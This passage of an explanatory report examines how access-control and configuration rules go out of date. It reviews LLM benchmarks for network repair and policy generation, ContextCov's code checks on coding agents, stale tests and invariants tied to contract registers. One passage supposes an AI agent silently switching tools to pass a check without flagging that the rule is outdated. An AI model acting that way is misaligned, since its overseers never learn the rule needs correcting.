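| 20 | 52.8% | 60.3% |
| 30 | 22.3% | 54.3% |
| 50 | 0% | 2.5% |

The diagnosis helped, but success fell sharply with 50 requests. The model had only 7 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence of what the best models can do. A program generated the requests and their answers from the faulty policies, so they don't show what the policies' owners wanted.

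*Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli et al., 2026) tested nine models, most of them leading commercial ones, on 231 networks with deliberate faults. The configurations averaged about 16,000 lines, and the faults usually affected less than 1% of the lines. The best model, GPT-5.2, fully repaired 25.5% of the networks without breaking anything else. Claude 4.5 Opus repaired 24.3% and caused less new damage on average. Neither model could test a repair and try again during the benchmark, and stronger models have since replaced both.

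In this benchmark, the right answer is whatever the network did before the researchers added the faults. That makes sense for a sudden failure, but if the earlier behavior was already outdated, a perfect score would mean restoring it.

Another approach is to have a model infer the intended rules from an application's code, comments and documentation. Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reparo* on 228 public projects that used one of three policy languages. Depending on the language, between 40.6% and 55.7% of the projects' own policies failed the official check for errors in form. The researchers had models write new policies without seeing the old ones, and had different models write tests.

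After repairs, at least 99% of the new policies passed the official check. They gave the expected answer in 98.2% to 99.6% of tests for one language, but only 76.3% to 80.2% for another. The researchers also reviewed 390 tests by hand and judged 91.5% to 96.9% of them correct.

Because the policies and tests come from the same material, they can share its mistakes. In one bookshop project, a comment gave a publisher called Dante access to a book from another publisher. If that arrangement had ended but the comment remained, one model might write an outdated permission and another an outdated test, and the test would pass.

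Policies written from precise instructions still need to be checked. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) found subtle errors in policies written by language models even when the models received the most exact description of the intended rules. For example, a model asked to let developers read project files might grant access to everything whose name begins with "project-", not just the project's data folder.

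### Do checks in code make AI agents more compliant?

An agent can overlook an instruction in a rule file, but a program can check the agent's work and reject violations. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) uses language models to turn rule files into such checks. Some block forbidden commands, some look for forbidden patterns in code, and others check dependencies between parts of a project. For rules that need judgment, a language model gives a warning instead.

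Sharma tested the system on 300 programming tasks from 12 projects. The same agent attempted each task under three conditions: with the rule file alone, with feedback from a second language model acting as a critic, and with feedback from the checks. In the last two conditions, the agent had up to five rounds to correct its work.

| Result | Rule file alone | Critic | Checks in code |
|---|---|---|---|
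| Final work broke no rule, according to the checks | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Final work broke no rule, according to the critic | 29.2% | 50.3% | 30.1% |
| Fixed the bug | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |

Sharma scored the work with the same checks that had given the agent feedback, which weakens the increase from 67.0% to 88.3% as evidence. The increase shows that agents can satisfy a check when they see why they failed it. The critic, which judged the rule file independently of the checks, found almost no difference between work done with the checks and work done with the rule file alone.

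The checks also raised some false alarms. They flagged 5,435 possible violations in the projects' existing code, and human reviewers judged 82.8% of a sample of 384 to be real. The critic's 50.3% in the first row may be an error, since the paper gives the same counts for that group under both scoring methods. The bug-fix results are more independent evidence because they rely on a standard set of tests. They suggest that the checks didn't hinder the agent and may have helped it.

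None of this shows what happens when a rule is outdated. Sharma had a model write the 12 rule files from the projects' existing documentation and added no outdated instructions. In principle, a check makes an outdated ban harder to ignore. Suppose a rule file says to use pnpm, a program for installing software components, but the team has gone back to npm, a similar program. Sharma's system would block npm, so a developer would have to change the command or correct the rule.

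Sharma argues that the project benefits either way, and that an agent could also propose a correction. But an agent working alone might switch to pnpm without proposing one, and the experiment didn't test which it would do. A check also doesn't help with an outdated permission, because it has nothing to block.

### When the tests are out of date

Suppose the invented company had run all three checks every night while its original five rules went out of date, and nobody had edited the rules or the tests. Every check would have kept passing, and change analysis would have found no difference.

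A test can then keep an outdated rule in place. The test that checks whether the partner can reach the order database still passes after the contract ends, and it fails when the technician deletes rule 3. If the company's software refuses any change that fails a test, it will block this deletion even though the deletion is correct. Otherwise, the technician may put the rule back, since a failed test looks like proof that somebody needs it.

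Deleting the test isn't always right either, because it may have failed while the partner is still shipping the last orders. To decide, the technician needs to know who wrote the test and why, as they would for a rule whose purpose everyone has forgotten.

Test data can also go out of date with the rule. At the Boston hospital whose thyroid alert stopped working for new patients, a test using an invented patient with the drug's old code would have kept passing.

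A test suite can even make people less likely to remove an outdated rule, because they have to find and delete both the rule and its test. But a failing test at least prompts someone to ask whether the rule is still needed, which a leftover rule that triggers no failures never does.

### Are a few invariants easier to keep current?

One reply is that an organization can keep a short list of invariants up to date even if it can't do so for thousands of rules. If checking each statement takes five minutes, a review of 2,000 rules takes 167 hours and a review of 20 invariants takes less than two. Even at half an hour per invariant, the review would take ten hours.

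Invariants can also be easier for the right person to judge. An accounts manager may not know what 10.9.0.20 is, but can say whether only the payroll team should see salaries.

Some organizations do rely on very short lists. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes how Stedi, a software company, built a solver-based system to prove that its staff accounts can never reach customers' data. Amazon offers a setting that blocks public access, and *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) explains that the setting's definition of "public" must not require extra information from the customer. Statements this general should rarely need changing.

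These examples show that a few invariants can be useful, but not whether owners keep a list of them current for years. Developers seldom changed the security rules in AI agents' rule files, but that could be due to neglect.

There is also a trade-off, because general invariants last longer but reveal fewer outdated rules. The order database shows this.

| Invariant | Does it reveal the former partner's access? | When does it need updating? |
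|---|---|---|
| The general public can't reach the database | No | Rarely |
| Only our two offices and the partner can reach it | Not until someone removes the partner from the statement | Whenever an office or partner changes |
| Only our offices and companies with a current contract can reach it | Yes, once the contract register shows that the contract has ended | Rarely, if the register is current |

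The last version works because it refers to a record that somebody already maintains for another reason. A program can look up the current contracts each night and compare them with the firewall. When the contract ends, the invariant fails even though nobody has edited the rules or the invariant. One university that Bauer and colleagues studied used the same idea by linking door cards to the registrar's records.

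This makes the register part of the rule set, so an error in the register can cut off a current partner or keep a former one connected. The invariant also needs a reliable link between each company and its addresses. If a partner moves to new addresses and nobody updates the link, the invariant will be wrong in the same way as the rule.

An owner's name can go out of date like any other label, because people leave. Naming a post, such as head of sales, is safer than naming a person, as long as whoever takes the post learns about the list.

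Some changes of intent, such as the invented company's promise that only its sales team would see a large customer's orders, don't appear in any register. A solver could have flagged rule 4, which admits all of head office, only if the head of sales had added the promise to the list.
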